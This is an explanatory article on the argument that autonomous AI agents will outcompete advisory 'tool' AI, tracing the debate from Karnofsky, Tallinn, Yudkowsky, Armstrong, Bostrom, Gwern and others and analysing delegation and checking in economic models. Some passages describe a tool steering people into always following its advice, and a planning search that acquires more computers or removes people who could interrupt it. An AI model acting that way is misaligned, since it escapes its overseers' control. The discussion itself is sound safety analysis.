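# The economic argument that agentic AI outcompetes tool AI

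## What do "tool AI" and "agent AI" mean, and what is claimed?

A tool AI computes an answer or a recommendation and shows it to a person, who decides what to do and does it. An agent AI, or agent, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out, using the result of each action to choose the next. For example, a program that lists flights is a tool, while a program that compares the flights and buys the ticket is an agent.

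The distinction became important in debates about AI safety, where some people proposed that very capable systems could be useful without being dangerous if humans took all the actions themselves. The economic argument is a reply to that proposal. Its proponents hold that agents will be faster, better informed and worth more to customers than tools, so firms, armies and individuals who insist on tools will lose ground to those who use agents, even if tools are safer.

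### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, based on an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well.

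Karnofsky argued that a programmer can usually switch a system between acting on its result and displaying it, because the calculation comes before the execution. IBM's Watson ran in "agent mode" when it spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In "tool mode" it could display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

The definition treats the data set, D, as fixed. If more data would improve the scores, the tool can report this and a person can decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky did allow a tool to take a small set of safe, predetermined actions to gather data, and suggested that programmers could gradually drop human review of data requests as each step proved reliable.

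The definition also describes a single pass, whereas today's agents make many. After each action, an agent observes the outcome, adds it to D and calculates again. A person using a tool can do the same by hand, carrying out each recommendation and typing in the result, but a forty-step task then requires the person to step in forty times. Much of the economic argument is based on this difference.

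### Google Maps as a tool

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky added that no single quantity drives the software's operations, so there is no reason for it to trick anyone.

However, drivers tend to follow the map's directions. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essay most closely associated with the economic argument, points out that directions have no purpose unless somebody follows them, and that traffic changes when enough people do. The changed traffic then affects the routes the product suggests. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, explains that Google predicts congestion using both aggregate location data from people who are navigating and each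 road's traffic history, then uses the predictions to pick routes. The traffic history also builds up from users' data over time, according to Google's *Data foundation*, a page for software developers.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated how navigation advice affects road use. They took trips from GPS data for Florence, Milan and Rome, sent a growing share of the cars along routes from Google Maps and other services, and had the remaining drivers choose their own routes with imperfect knowledge. In heavy traffic, cars used 12% to 14% fewer road segments in Florence, 10% to 14% fewer in Rome and 4% to 7% fewer in Milan when every driver followed a service than when none did. At low adoption, the number of segments in use rose very slightly. The routes were based on typical rather than live traffic, so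 the simulation leaves out how the changed traffic would alter later recommendations.

Cornacchia and colleagues could not inspect the navigation services' algorithms, and assumed that each service finds the best route for one driver without trying to coordinate traffic across the city. If so, Google Maps is a tool rather than an agent by Karnofsky's definition, because the driver makes every turn and the software does not choose routes for their effect on traffic. The driver's decision can still become a formality, and then the practical difference from an agent is small.

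Google has since moved Google Maps toward agent AI. In August 2026, it added what *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) called "agentic capabilities" to Ask Maps, the app's chatbot. *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (Holt, 2026) reported that in November the chatbot gained the ability to call businesses and book appointments. *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) reported that the same update added itineraries and a search of saved lists, and that some features were available only in the United States.

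### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy means the share of an agent's actions that it takes without a person approving them first, so it is a matter of degree.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Lists open restaurants on the route and recommends a dish | Chooses, orders and pays |
| Action with approval of each step | Proposes a restaurant, then a dish, then payment, and carries out each one after a yes | Approves or refuses every step |
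| Action with review at the end | Picks the restaurant, fills the cart and stops | Checks the whole order and confirms it |
| Action without review | Picks, orders and pays | Collects the food |

Ask Maps falls between the two middle rows. In Daniel's account, the chatbot finds restaurants, the person picks one, the chatbot puts the dish in the cart, and the person reviews and completes the order. Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when it cannot continue until a person approves or carries out a step.

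Scales of this kind predate current AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarizes documents on demand. An approver supplies passwords and signs off on important actions. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but otherwise waits for the report. Other scales name the AI's role instead, so similar labels can mean different things. In two scales reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "AI as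 a consultant" describes a system that contributes only when a human calls on it, while "user as a consultant" describes an agent that takes the lead.

The model and its software stay the same at every level of the example, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision by developers, separate from capability. Developers can have a very capable agent ask permission before each action, or let a simple one run unattended all day. The economic competition between tools and agents is therefore partly between settings of the same product, and a customer may change the setting from one task to the next.

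Actual use often falls in the middle of the scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent. When the agent also made most of the planning decisions, each instruction led to about 16 actions. These numbers understate overall autonomy because they come from interactive sessions, and a substantial amount of use takes place without a person present. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

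### How systems learn and how they come to act

A system that learns from fixed examples is given a set of inputs with correct answers. In Gwern's example, the inputs are chemical structures, and each has a label recording whether it turned out to be a useful drug. During training, an algorithm compares the system's guess for a structure with the label and adjusts the system's internal numbers so that the next guess is slightly closer. After many rounds, the system can rate unlabeled structures, and doctors decide which ones to test in patients. The system does not choose its examples or change them through its guesses.

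A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. A drug-discovery system might choose which compound a laboratory makes next, receive the test result, and choose again. Its choices determine what data it gets, so it has to try some compounds it has little data on. Rewards may also arrive long after the actions that earned them, which makes learning slow. Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn something complex from nothing, but defends it as the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

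A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large, fixed collection. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program that runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a description of the software it may operate, such as a web browser or a calendar. The model returns text requesting an operation, such as a search for dentists with an opening on Tuesday. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning, acting and observing that repeats until the system reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. The programmer can choose whether the program pauses for human approval before each operation.

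Confusingly, engineers call the software in this loop "tools" and speak of "tool use" when a model operates it. Tool use is a feature of agents because it lets a model act, whereas a "tool AI" leaves action to people. For example, a chatbot that sends emails through a mail program uses a tool but is not a tool AI.

A system can, however, use software to look things up and still leave decisions to people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor, which must remain honest and have no goals of its own, and a surrounding program that may run searches and database lookups under explicit, audited rules. This separation is partly a response to the worry that agents would outcompete any system unable to gather information. The paper leaves a version with full agentic capabilities to future work.

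### The five claims

The economic argument consists of five claims, which can be true or false independently of each other.

One claim is that agents are faster because they do not wait for people. People read slowly, sleep and have other work, which limits the speed of any process that needs their approval. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed (an instance of Amdahl's law).

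The claim about information is that a system does better when it can choose its next question, search or experiment based on what it has already learned. Armstrong (2012) makes a modest version of this claim in *Tools versus agents*. He judges tools very effective for finding a route between towns, but agents much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. Karnofsky answers that a tool can ask for the data it lacks. He thereby concedes that the data is valuable, but leaves open how much of a disadvantage it is to have to ask.

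Gwern also counts a system's internal choices as actions. He argues that a system that can choose which parts of an input to examine and how long to work on a problem should get better answers from the same computing power. This claim differs from the others because a system could make all these choices and still do nothing in the world except report its answer.

The claim about learning from use is that agents improve faster because they generate a record of actions and consequences that developers can use to train the next version. Tools can also learn from their users, as Google Maps does, so the claim must be that agents provide more or better data than a tool gets by recording what people do with its advice.

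The last claim is that customers value a finished task more than advice, because advice is only a step toward the result they want. Gwern writes of Google Maps that "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving." *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) similarly contrasts a system that writes a travel itinerary with one that also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveler's other plans. The finished task is worth more only if it is right, or if checking it takes less work than doing it.

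### The weak and the strong conclusion

The argument may support the weak conclusion that agents will be widely used, or the much stronger one that they will displace tools operated by people, because anyone who uses only tools will fall behind.

The weak conclusion is now hard to dispute. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. People also delegated work to automated agents before language models existed. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a natural progression in office automation, from a script that answers a question, to a tool, to an agent that runs with as little human input as possible. The administrator let a script run this way only after it had proved reliable, and had learned how to do so safely through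 "long experience and many errors."

Gwern argues for the strong conclusion and calls reliance on tool AI a highly unstable equilibrium. Part of the argument is a short proof that the best agent should match the best tool where action does not help and beat it where action does, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to make up for what it loses while exploring. It also leaves out the person who operates the tool and the harm a mistake could do.

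Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects buyers to prefer them "unless they're considerably worse." The strong conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Most people would risk an agent ordering the wrong dinner to save five minutes. In a payment system or a hospital, a slightly higher error rate may make the agent considerably worse.

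## Where did the argument come from?

The economic argument began as a side issue in a dispute about the Singularity Institute, a research charity (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that studied how to keep very capable AI from harming people. Holden Karnofsky was looking into the institute in 2011. Its staff expected such AI to act on its own, but he saw no reason why it had to. Much of the later case for agents consists of replies to him.

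### The 2011 exchange

Karnofsky raised the question in a phone call that May with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, and they continued by email until late June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a "Google Maps AGI", a system with general intelligence that only gives directions.

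Karnofsky sketched tool AI in a few lines of code, an early version of the definition he gave later. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, and reports the highest-scoring action. He thought only the prediction step needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

Tallinn doubted that such a program would remain a tool, because somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but thought people would connect software to the world only once they were very confident it was safe.

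On May 25, Tallinn added competition to the argument. If several groups had such systems, he argued, each would face "enormous strategic pressure" to improve its system's predictions and reduce the time the system spent waiting for a human. This was already the economic argument's claim about speed, although Tallinn had strategic rivals in mind rather than companies.

Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but did not think it mattered much. He expected a reckless owner to use the first such system to develop superweapons and take control, so a one-day lead could be decisive and faster operators would have no time to pull ahead. His answer does not cover an ordinary market, where many firms have similar systems for years and small time savings add up.

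Tallinn and Karnofsky ended with very different estimates of the chance that the first general AI would be a harmless reporting system that nobody would use to build another kind. Tallinn put it at less than 10% and probably less than 1%. He summarized Karnofsky's estimate as above 99%, and Karnofsky replied that the summary might be close enough for their purposes.

### The 2012 critique and Yudkowsky's reply

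Karnofsky published his critique of the institute the next year. Gwern's essay dates it to 2013, but the post already had an update in September 2012. Karnofsky argued that a tool should be "our default picture" of advanced AI, because practically all existing software could run as a tool and he expected calculating and acting to stay separate in more intelligent systems.

By then, some people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He did not try to refute this, but replied that a programmer who released an agent for that reason would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to use the institute's research. He said the remedy would be security measures that prevented people from launching unsafe agents. That may be a fair reply to a charity seeking donations, but it does not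 refute the economic argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in 2012 that Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory and a car changes its fuel mix without a person's approval. Factory robots move parts themselves instead of signaling a worker to move them. People notice the programs that ask for their input and overlook the rest. Yudkowsky attributed this to a general tradeoff in which human advice usually takes too many resources or adds too little.

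He also doubted that people could judge a plan just by seeing it. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more capable system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as predicted. In such cases the person approves the plan on trust, which adds delay but not much of a check. However, Yudkowsky's examples of unsupervised software are narrow programs that engineers can test many times before release, so they are weaker evidence about systems that devise new plans.

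Commenters on Karnofsky's post had already applied the argument to financial markets. One predicted that software advising human traders would lose to automated systems that trade within milliseconds. Another pointed out that human traders still existed and would presumably earn more with a clever adviser. The first replied that only algorithms could compete in the fastest trading, but people with tools still dominated trading that was at least a million times slower. He guessed that the human share was shrinking. On this view, whether agents or tools win depends on how quickly a task must be done.

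### Armstrong and Bostrom

Stuart Armstrong's short post *Tools want to become agents*, which grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey, gives a different reason why a tool might become an agent. Suppose a person asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan could do this without being explicit about it, by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

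A commenter objected that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop would have no reason to create an agent. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. In a more mundane case, a warehouse manager might ask software for the cheapest way to handle orders. The software may well recommend that the manager let it place them, even if it has no hidden motive. The manager can still refuse, so Armstrong's point depends on how much the manager would lose by refusing.

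Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed tools alongside "oracles", systems that only answer questions, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he considered whether ordinary special-purpose software could make general AI unnecessary. He thought not, because a modern economy contains too many kinds of task. Even if programmers could write software for all of them, some of the tasks would have changed and new ones would have appeared before the project was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself, and discover which new tasks needed doing, would therefore have a great advantage. (Eric Drexler later argued that narrow systems would win economically after all.)

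Bostrom's case is mainly for generality, which differs from autonomy because a system could learn any new task and still only give advice. He had a separate reason to expect tools to become agents. A powerful tool has to search for solutions, and a sophisticated search requires planning where to look first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computers. Such a search might produce a plan to acquire more computers or remove people who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that deliberately building an agent might be better, because programmers could more easily see what criteria determined its output.

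Karnofsky came partway toward his critics in 2016. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarizes a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which gives his reasons. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, and now thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also noticed that AI researchers who discussed Bostrom's book did not use his distinction between tools and agents. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. This adds development cost to the argument. Buyers with no preference might still end up with agents, because agents were cheaper to develop.

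### Gwern's two halves

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates from the same year, though Gwern has revised it since. The first half covers the economic argument, which Gwern introduces as the most common objection to tool AI. Gwern makes the claims about speed and finished tasks there, and adds that the gain from removing the person who approves each step grows as the AI improves.

One of Gwern's examples is the American military drone program, which expanded so quickly that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee the aircraft. Gwern saw signs that the pressure was reducing human control to a formality, and expected the Pentagon to move toward full autonomy despite its promises. In this example, both the shortage of overseers and the speed of combat push the military toward autonomy.

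The second half claims that agency makes a system more intelligent. By agency Gwern means the ability to choose, at any stage of the system's construction or use:

| Stage | What the system chooses |
|---|---|
| Answering a question | Which parts of the input to examine, and how long to compute |
| Training | Which examples to practice on, and how large each adjustment should be |
| Collecting data | Which unlabeled example to ask a person about |
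| Design | How many layers of calculation the system should have |
| Acting in an environment | Which experiment to run or which move to play |

In each case, a good choice concentrates effort where the system has most to learn. Gwern's example for the last row is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself and reaching positions that weren't in the collection.

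Earlier writers had argued that tools were an unstable equilibrium because even if everyone used them, each user could gain by switching to an agent. They attributed this gain to better action, so a user who mainly wanted good answers, such as a research institute happy to run its own experiments, had little reason to switch. The second half of Gwern's essay removes that exception by arguing that agents also give better answers. If so, even someone who wants only advice should get it from an agent, and those who stay with tools fall behind "on two dimensions (and not just one)".

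This is the essay's most original part, but it proves less than it appears to. Most rows of the table describe choices carried out entirely inside a computer, and AlphaGo played its training games in a simulation. A program trained that way could still show its best move to a human player and wait, which would make it a tool by Karnofsky's definition. The second dimension counts against tools only where the better answer requires action in the world, such as a real experiment. Gwern replies that many layers, rather than one hard boundary, separate an algorithm from its environment, and that a system can do more when it controls more of those layers. He concedes that the extra choices make systems harder to build and can require much more computing power to train.

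### Shah and Carlsmith

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished acting in the world from pursuing a long-term goal, which the earlier debate had often treated as the same thing. He gave the example of a system trained to imitate another agent, which can act without pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected that a good imitator of a person with goals would have to acquire something like those goals to choose its actions in new situations.

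Shah accepted much of the economic case. He agreed that people have goals, and that once an AI is much more intelligent than its operator, it is probably best to delegate most or all decisions to it. But he argued that a person could also decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. Shah thought such a system could be extremely powerful, though he did not claim it would be safe. He also questioned whether reinforcement learning could produce every kind of agent a market might want, since a system learning to run a company by trial and error would have to run companies from beginning to end many times.

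In a follow-up, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) concluded that very intelligent systems would quite likely pursue goals by default, for reasons of economic efficiency, but added that this was "not set in stone". Customers who want finished tasks create demand for systems that act, but not obviously for systems with goals that last beyond the task.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) made the economic argument one step in a longer argument. Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, focused on systems that pursue objectives by making and carrying out plans, using a model of the world. The first two of his six premises are that such systems will become possible and affordable to build, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He gave each premise its own rough probability, so he allowed that the incentives could turn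 out to be weak, whereas Gwern had presented the pressure as always there. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require agents to displace tools, since tools could survive in many uses even if the incentives to build agents are strong.

### Scoring the predictions

In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, a reader of LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky had published his critique, asked whose predictions had held up. The reader credited Karnofsky with predicting something like the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was ultimately proving right, because companies were trying to turn their models into agents as fast as they could.

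Another participant was tempted to call it a draw. Language models had turned out to be far more general than Karnofsky's side had expected, yet they were "extremely non-agentic", which surprised the participant, who had assumed that so much general ability would require agency. The result also counted against reading Bostrom's argument as a case for agents, because one program could now help with tasks across the whole economy and still only return text. A third participant expected the gap between generality and agency to close unless people coordinated to prevent it. This participant said the prediction would have been very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without humans, and nobody had coordinated to slow agents down.

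Three years later, the best systems take long series of actions without humans, so calling it a wash is no longer accurate. Karnofsky was right that developers could separate calculating from acting, and the first widely used language models did behave like tools. But the separation also made it easy to add acting back. The loop that turns a language model into an agent is close to the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011.

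*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a recent restatement that relies more on what companies are doing than on theory. It says AI companies make their systems agentic because "it makes business sense": users want agents and investors are excited about them. It cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and similar announcements by Microsoft, Google and xAI. These announcements show what companies hope to sell, but they are poor evidence that agents outperform people with tools. The supplement also claims that training systems to complete harder and longer tasks tends to make them take more initiative, whether or not their developers want it. This claim does not depend on demand for agents.

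Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which sells agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the common view that AI developers are trapped in a race they would all prefer to slow down. Some developers do not believe in the risks, and others may accept them. If he is right, competition only partly explains the move to agents, since some developers would build them even without rivals.

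## How is the argument stated in economic terms?

Competition favors agents only if they are worth more than tools after subtracting the costs of running, checking and correcting them. Gwern's short proof that an agent can always match a tool leaves out most of these costs. In economic models that include some of them, agents have the advantage under narrower conditions.

### The superset argument

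A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in every situation. A tool can follow any policy that consists only of giving answers. An agent can follow all of those policies and also policies that involve acting. The best choice from a large set cannot be worse than the best choice from a smaller set inside it, so:

best agent policy ≥ best tool policy

The proof in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relies on an agent being able to do what a tool does. For example, an agent that holds a company credit card can still write a travel plan without booking the trip.

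The proof compares the best possible policies, but training usually finds a good policy rather than the best one. A larger set of policies takes longer to search and contains more ways to go wrong. With the same data and budget, a travel agent might end up with worse plans than a travel planner, or buy a ticket when the traveler only wanted to know the price. Gwern's assumption of sufficient data partly addresses this problem.

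Exploration also has to be cheap, because a learning agent finds out whether an action helps by trying it. If an agent's mistakes while learning cost $5,000 and it then saves $1 on every order, it needs 5,000 orders to break even. Gwern assumes there is enough time for this, which may be true for a large online shop but not for a firm that closes ten deals a year.

Finally, the argument holds only if the power to act costs nothing when the agent doesn't use it. An attacker may trick an agent that holds a payment password into paying, even if the agent's best policy is never to pay. The owner therefore has to buy security and perhaps insurance that a tool would not need. Gwern does not list this condition with the proof, but says elsewhere in the essay that fear of a drone fleet being hacked could slow adoption.

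Even when all three conditions hold, the proof does not show how large the agent's advantage is, and it could be zero. A firm deciding what to buy needs to compare costs.

### Costs per task

The expected cost of a task has four parts:

cost = (human time × wage) + computing + (chance of rework × cost of rework) + (chance of an undetected error × cost of that error)

The numbers below are invented to show how the parts interact. A worker paid $60 an hour can either do a task with a tool or give the task to an agent and check the result. If the agent's work fails the check, the worker redoes the task with the tool.

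| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's time | 60 minutes: $60 | 10 minutes: $10 |
| Computing | $1 | $8 |
| Rework | None | 20% of runs at $61 each: $12.20 |
| Cost before undetected errors | $61 | $30.20 |
| Tasks with an undetected error | 0.5% | 2% |

The agent saves $30.80 per task but lets through 1.5 more errors per hundred tasks. It therefore costs more overall only if an undetected error costs more than $30.80 ÷ 0.015, or about $2,050. At $500 per error, the full cost per task is $63.50 with the tool and $40.20 with the agent. At $5,000 per error, it is $86 with the tool and $130.20 with the agent.

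Failures that the worker catches matter much less. Before counting undetected errors, the agent would still be cheaper even if the worker had to redo 70% of its runs, because a failed run wastes only $18. This supports Gwern's claim that it can be worthwhile to replace a person with an AI that is worse in many respects but much cheaper or faster. However, it depends on the ten-minute check reliably distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. If a better check halved the agent's undetected errors to 1% at no extra cost, the break-even point would rise to $6,160. If the better check took an extra half hour, it would use up almost all of the saving.

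The same firm could sensibly use the agent for routine invoices, where a mistake costs $100, and a person with a tool for tax filings, where a mistake costs $10,000. The comparison also leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which can matter more than wages when other work has to wait for the result.

### Checking once per chain

Most work consists of several steps, and a firm can choose where to put the human checks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that must complete every step in a fixed order. A person can do a step manually, or AI can do it and a person can review the result, which they call augmentation. AI can also do several consecutive steps, passing each result to the next, with a person reviewing only the final result, which they call a chain.

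Each step has a probability q that the AI succeeds. If the final result is wrong, the person starts the whole chain again. The expected human time for a chain is therefore:

time to prompt and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain is more likely to fail, but the time for each check stays the same. Suppose a chain takes T minutes of human time on average. Adding a neighboring step with success probability q raises the average to T/q. The firm should add the step if the increase, T/q − T, is smaller than the time the step would take outside the chain.

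It can be worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better, if the person then checks only the final result. Suppose an analyst has to fetch some data and then write a report. Fetching the data takes 10 minutes by hand. With AI, the analyst spends 10 minutes on prompting and checking, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time, so the average with retries is 11.1 minutes. This step alone is therefore faster by hand. Writing the report takes an hour by hand, but also averages 11.1 minutes with AI. Choosing the faster method for each step separately takes 21.1 minutes in total. If the AI does both steps and the analyst checks only the report, the average is 10 ÷ 0.81, or 12.3 minutes. Giving the AI both steps remains faster as long as it fetches the right data more than about 53% of the time.

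The order of the steps also matters. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, each step takes five units of time by hand, or one unit to prompt the AI and check its work. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but succeeds at the hard half only 10% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, a ten-step job takes 30 units at best. If all the easy steps come first, the AI can do them in one chain, and the job takes 26. Demirer and colleagues compare preparing a lecture, where research, slides and examples are grouped together, with tutoring, where the same activities alternate with a student's questions.

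Better AI may therefore bring little benefit until it makes a new chain worthwhile. Another of their examples has two steps, one that is short but requires an expert and is hard for AI, and one that is long, simple and easy for AI. Cost is worker skill multiplied by time, and AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below a quality of 0.25, people do everything, at a cost of 18. Between 0.25 and 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the simple step. Above 0.77, AI does both steps as a chain and a less skilled worker checks the result. By their formulas, raising quality from 0.71 to 0.76 saves about 0.2, while raising it from 0.77 to 0.82 saves about 4.4.

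This is the clearest economic reason to prefer an agent to a tool, since a tool that returns every result to a person cannot form a chain. However, Demirer and colleagues assume that the person always recognizes a failed chain. In the two-step example, a less skilled worker has to notice the AI's mistakes in an expert's step without seeing that step. If the worker misses some of them, the firm cuts its visible labor costs but ends up with undetected errors. They also assume that failures are independent, so a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. But an AI that misunderstood the request may repeat its mistake.

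To test the model, Demirer and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O*NET, a US database. They counted a task as done by AI if it appeared in Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, leaving out tasks whose conversations Anthropic had entirely filtered. They then had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

AI tasks came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in 1,000 random reorderings. Occupations also used AI for a smaller share of their tasks when the tasks suitable for AI were scattered. A 10-point increase in the measure of scatter was associated with a decrease of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in that share under a broad definition of suitable tasks, but there was no reliable relationship under a narrow one.

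They also compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI was about 12 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task immediately before or after it. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when they compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity. Tasks two places away made almost no difference after these adjustments.

Demirer and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal. The average run was only 1.45 tasks long, so most runs were a single task, and the data do not record whether anyone checked one step's result before it was used in the next. For tasks that Anthropic classifies as automated, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. The test shows that AI use clusters within jobs, as the model predicts, but not that firms save money by removing checks.

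### When workers stop checking

In the chaining model, the firm decides how much to check, but in many workplaces the worker decides and the employer bears much of the cost of a missed error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task.

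The probability that a delegated task succeeds is:

p_AI + (1 − p_AI) × c × p_worker

Here p_AI and p_worker are the success rates of the AI and the worker, and c is the probability that the check catches an error. More effort raises c, but with diminishing returns. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task.

For any given amount of checking, the worker's benefit rises or falls in a straight line as the share of delegated tasks grows. The highest point on a straight line is always at one end, so the worker does best to delegate either nothing or everything. Huang and colleagues show that this leaves three possible outcomes:

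| Worker | Best choice for the worker |
|---|---|
| Efficient at the task, poor at catching errors | Do the task by hand |
| Inefficient at the task, poor at catching errors | Delegate without checking |
| Good at catching errors | Delegate and check |

A small change in ability can move a worker abruptly from one row to another. In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average. A worker who is very poor at checking will therefore do the task by hand if it takes 1.3 units of effort, but delegate it if it takes 1.5. At the switching point, the employer loses 2.6 units from additional failures and gets back only about 0.4 from the effort saved.

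Better AI can make the result worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by delegating, so workers whose effort is between 0.7 and 1.4 units also stop doing the task themselves, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Workers who were already delegating without checks improve from 65% to 70%, so the overall effect depends on the size of each group.

This reveals a gap in the superset argument. AI gives workers an extra option they can ignore, so it cannot leave them worse off, but it can still hurt their employer, because the workers decide whether to use it. A firm could therefore adopt agents quickly, with enthusiastic staff, and lose money as a result.

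The switch is abrupt partly because the model assumes a straight line. When Huang and colleagues make each additional bit of delegation more costly than the last, some workers delegate only part of the time, and the switch becomes gradual. Employers can also reward checking if they can observe it. This makes careful delegation more common in the model, but some workers still delegate more than is good for the employer.

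Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities using data from radiologists reading chest X-rays. They count a case as a success only if the diagnosis matches the experts' on all 14 conditions. For one radiologist with 38 cases, the success rate was 44.7% without the AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI alone had a success rate of 36.8%. The AI cut the radiologist's average time per case by about a third. From these numbers, they estimate that the radiologist detected only about 9% of the AI's errors.

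They acknowledge that this is an illustration rather than a test. The difference between working alone and with the AI is two cases out of 38. The radiologist also made the final diagnosis in every case, so the AI was a tool by Karnofsky's definition, even though the work counts as delegated in the model. Unchecked reliance is therefore a drawback of both tools and agents, and a fair comparison has to count it for both.

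### Who gains from autonomy?

These models describe one firm or one worker at a time, but if every firm can use AI, wages and computing prices change too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a whole economy of people who solve problems. Each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve alone. People can attempt problems or advise others who are stuck. Each question uses some of the adviser's time, whether or not the adviser knows the answer.

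Firms can also rent AI, which has one fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can attempt problems or give advice. Non-autonomous AI can only advise people, so it is a tool. Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is higher with autonomous AI, but that the least knowledgeable people earn more with non-autonomous AI. People near the top of the knowledge range earn more with autonomous AI.

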